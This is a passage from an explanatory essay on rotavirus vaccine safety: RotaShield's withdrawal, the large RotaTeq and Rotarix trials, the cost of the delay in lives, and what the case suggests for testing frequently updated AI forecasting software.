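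In trials before licensing, five of the 10,054 infants who received the vaccine developed the condition, compared with one of the 4,633 who did not. Chance could easily explain that difference. A vaccine that causes one extra case per 10,000 infants would, on average, cause only about one in a vaccinated group that size, and it would cause none 37% of the time.

By July 1999, a national system that collects reports of possible side effects had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. The number itself was not alarming. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) explained in *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) that the condition sent about 51 in 100,000 infants to hospital each year before the vaccine existed. Doctors had given roughly 1.5 million doses, so about 15 cases would have occurred by coincidence in the week after a dose:

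1,500,000 × 0.00051 / 52 ≈ 15

Twelve of the 15 reported cases had begun in that week, and 13 had followed the first of the three doses. Reporting was voluntary, so the true number was probably higher. Early results from two other studies also pointed to a risk. The CDC recommended a pause on 16 July, and Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October.

Murphy and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine*, compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 who had not. The risk was about 22 times the usual level 3 to 14 days after the first dose. They estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants. Experts later settled on about one in 10,000.

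Better testing had fixed the polio vaccine, but it could not fix RotaShield, because Wyeth had made RotaShield correctly and nobody knew how to remove the risk. No other rotavirus vaccine was licensed in the United States, but the country could wait for one because rotavirus killed only about 20 to 60 American children a year. It put tens of thousands in hospital, but most could get fluids in time.

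### Why the next trials needed more than 60,000 infants

Merck and GlaxoSmithKline had to show that their vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, did not share RotaShield's risk. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a risk of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes 30,000 vaccinated infants without a case. An equally large placebo group brings the total to 60,000.

The placebo group is necessary because some infants develop intussusception without being vaccinated. *Safety and Efficacy of a Pentavalent Human–Bovine (WC3) Reassortant Rotavirus Vaccine* (Vesikari et al., 2006) reports on RotaTeq's trial of 68,038 infants. Six vaccinated infants and five in the placebo group developed intussusception within 42 days of any of the three doses. At the normal rate, about six cases would be expected among 34,000 infants over that time. Without the placebo group, the six cases after vaccination might have looked like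 evidence that RotaTeq carried the same risk as RotaShield.

Even so, six cases against five is weak evidence. A risk like RotaShield's would have added only three or four cases, and a difference of nine to five could still be due to chance. The timing is more informative because RotaShield's risk was concentrated soon after the first dose. None of the roughly 34,000 infants who received RotaTeq had a confirmed case within 42 days of that dose. If RotaTeq had caused one case per 10,000 infants in that period, the chance of seeing none would have been e^(−3.4), or about 3%.

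The Rotarix trial had a similar result. *Safety and Efficacy of an Attenuated Vaccine against Severe Rotavirus Gastroenteritis* (Ruiz-Palacios et al., 2006) reports on 63,225 infants, mostly in Latin America. Within 31 days of a dose, there were six cases of intussusception in the vaccine group and seven in the placebo group. Each of the two trials was more than four times as large as the earlier RotaShield trials combined.

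The FDA licensed RotaTeq in February 2006, about six years and four months after RotaShield's withdrawal, and Rotarix in April 2008, about eight and a half years after it. The larger trials account for only part of that time, because both companies also had to show that their vaccines worked.

The share of American children aged 19 to 35 months who had received all their doses then rose steadily, from 44% in 2009 to 73% in 2013, according to the CDC's National Immunization Survey. That was still well below the figure for some older vaccines. Distrust may explain some of the gap, but so do age limits. To reduce the risk of intussusception, American guidelines recommend that infants start before 15 weeks and finish by eight months, so a child who misses the start cannot catch up.

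### Lives lost to the delay

*Global Illness and Deaths Caused by Rotavirus Disease in Children* (Parashar et al., 2003) estimated that rotavirus killed about 440,000 children a year, most of them in the poorest countries. It put the risk of dying from rotavirus by the age of five at one in 293, or about 34 in every 10,000 children. Giving 10,000 children a vaccine that prevented half of those deaths would save 17 of them and cause about one case of intussusception. Even if every such case were fatal, the vaccine would save far more children than it killed.

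If such a vaccine had reached only a fifth of the world's children, each year of delay would have led to about 44,000 more deaths. This estimate assumes both the coverage and the level of protection, and poor countries might not have been able to buy the vaccine that early. But the ethicist Charles Weijer was right to argue in 2000 that its benefits might outweigh its risks in developing countries.

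The main reply is that few health ministers could have offered their countries' children a vaccine that the United States had judged too dangerous for its own. The vaccine would have saved nobody if it went unused, and the large trials gave ministers evidence they could defend. The delay was also shorter in some places. Mexico licensed Rotarix in 2004, four years before the United States, and the main trial had included Latin American infants. The World Health Organization recommended rotavirus vaccination for all countries only in 2009, after trials in poorer countries, where the vaccines protected a smaller share of children.

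Later events support the reply to some extent. In March 2010 the FDA asked doctors to stop using Rotarix after researchers found genetic material from a pig virus in it. The agency lifted the pause in May, after 53 days, citing among other things the vaccine's strong safety record. Further monitoring showed that the new vaccines carried a small risk of intussusception, which the trials had been too small to detect. *Intussusception Risk and Health Benefits of Rotavirus Vaccination in Mexico and Brazil* (Patel et al., 2011) put the risk from Rotarix at about one in 51,000 infants in Mexico and one in 68,000 in Brazil. It estimated that each year the vaccine caused five deaths in the two countries and prevented about 1,300.

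Both countries continued to vaccinate, perhaps less because of the trials than because the risk was smaller and deaths had visibly fallen. RotaShield was withdrawn before any such fall could be seen. The trials did not prove that the new vaccines were free of the risk, but they brought the vaccines into use, which produced better evidence.

Patel and colleagues (2012), in *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination*, estimated that dropping the stricter age limits in developing countries would prevent about 47,200 more rotavirus deaths and cause 294 more deaths from intussusception. The World Health Organization relaxed its advice soon afterwards.

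### Fixed doses and changing software

A dose of RotaTeq sold this year is meant to be the same product that infants received in the trial, so the trial results still apply. Results for an AI model that changes every few months don't carry over in the same way. If the supplier replaced the model every three months, the wholesaler in the invented example could collect only about 9,000 failure-free forecasts per version, far fewer than the 30,000 needed to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000. Requiring a trial as large as RotaTeq's for every version would in effect ban updates.

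Vaccines change too, so the contrast is only partial. Cutter's lots came from a factory that had not supplied the field trial, and new filters unintentionally altered the product. After 1955, regulators paid more attention to how manufacturers made the vaccine, including the lots that failed. A software buyer can ask for similar information, such as a list of changes and the results of every test the supplier ran. If a supplier repeats a failed test until the system passes and reports only the pass, it leaves out the failures, as the vaccine manufacturers' records did.

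Software also has advantages over vaccines. Engineers can rerun last year's 30,000 forecasts with a new version overnight and compare the results with actual sales, without putting anyone at risk. They can also restore the previous version within minutes, whereas an injection is irreversible. These advantages justify a lighter standard of proof before release for a forecasting tool whose orders the wholesaler can cancel. The case for a lighter standard is much weaker for a system such as a robotaxi, whose first serious error may injure someone before anyone can switch it off.
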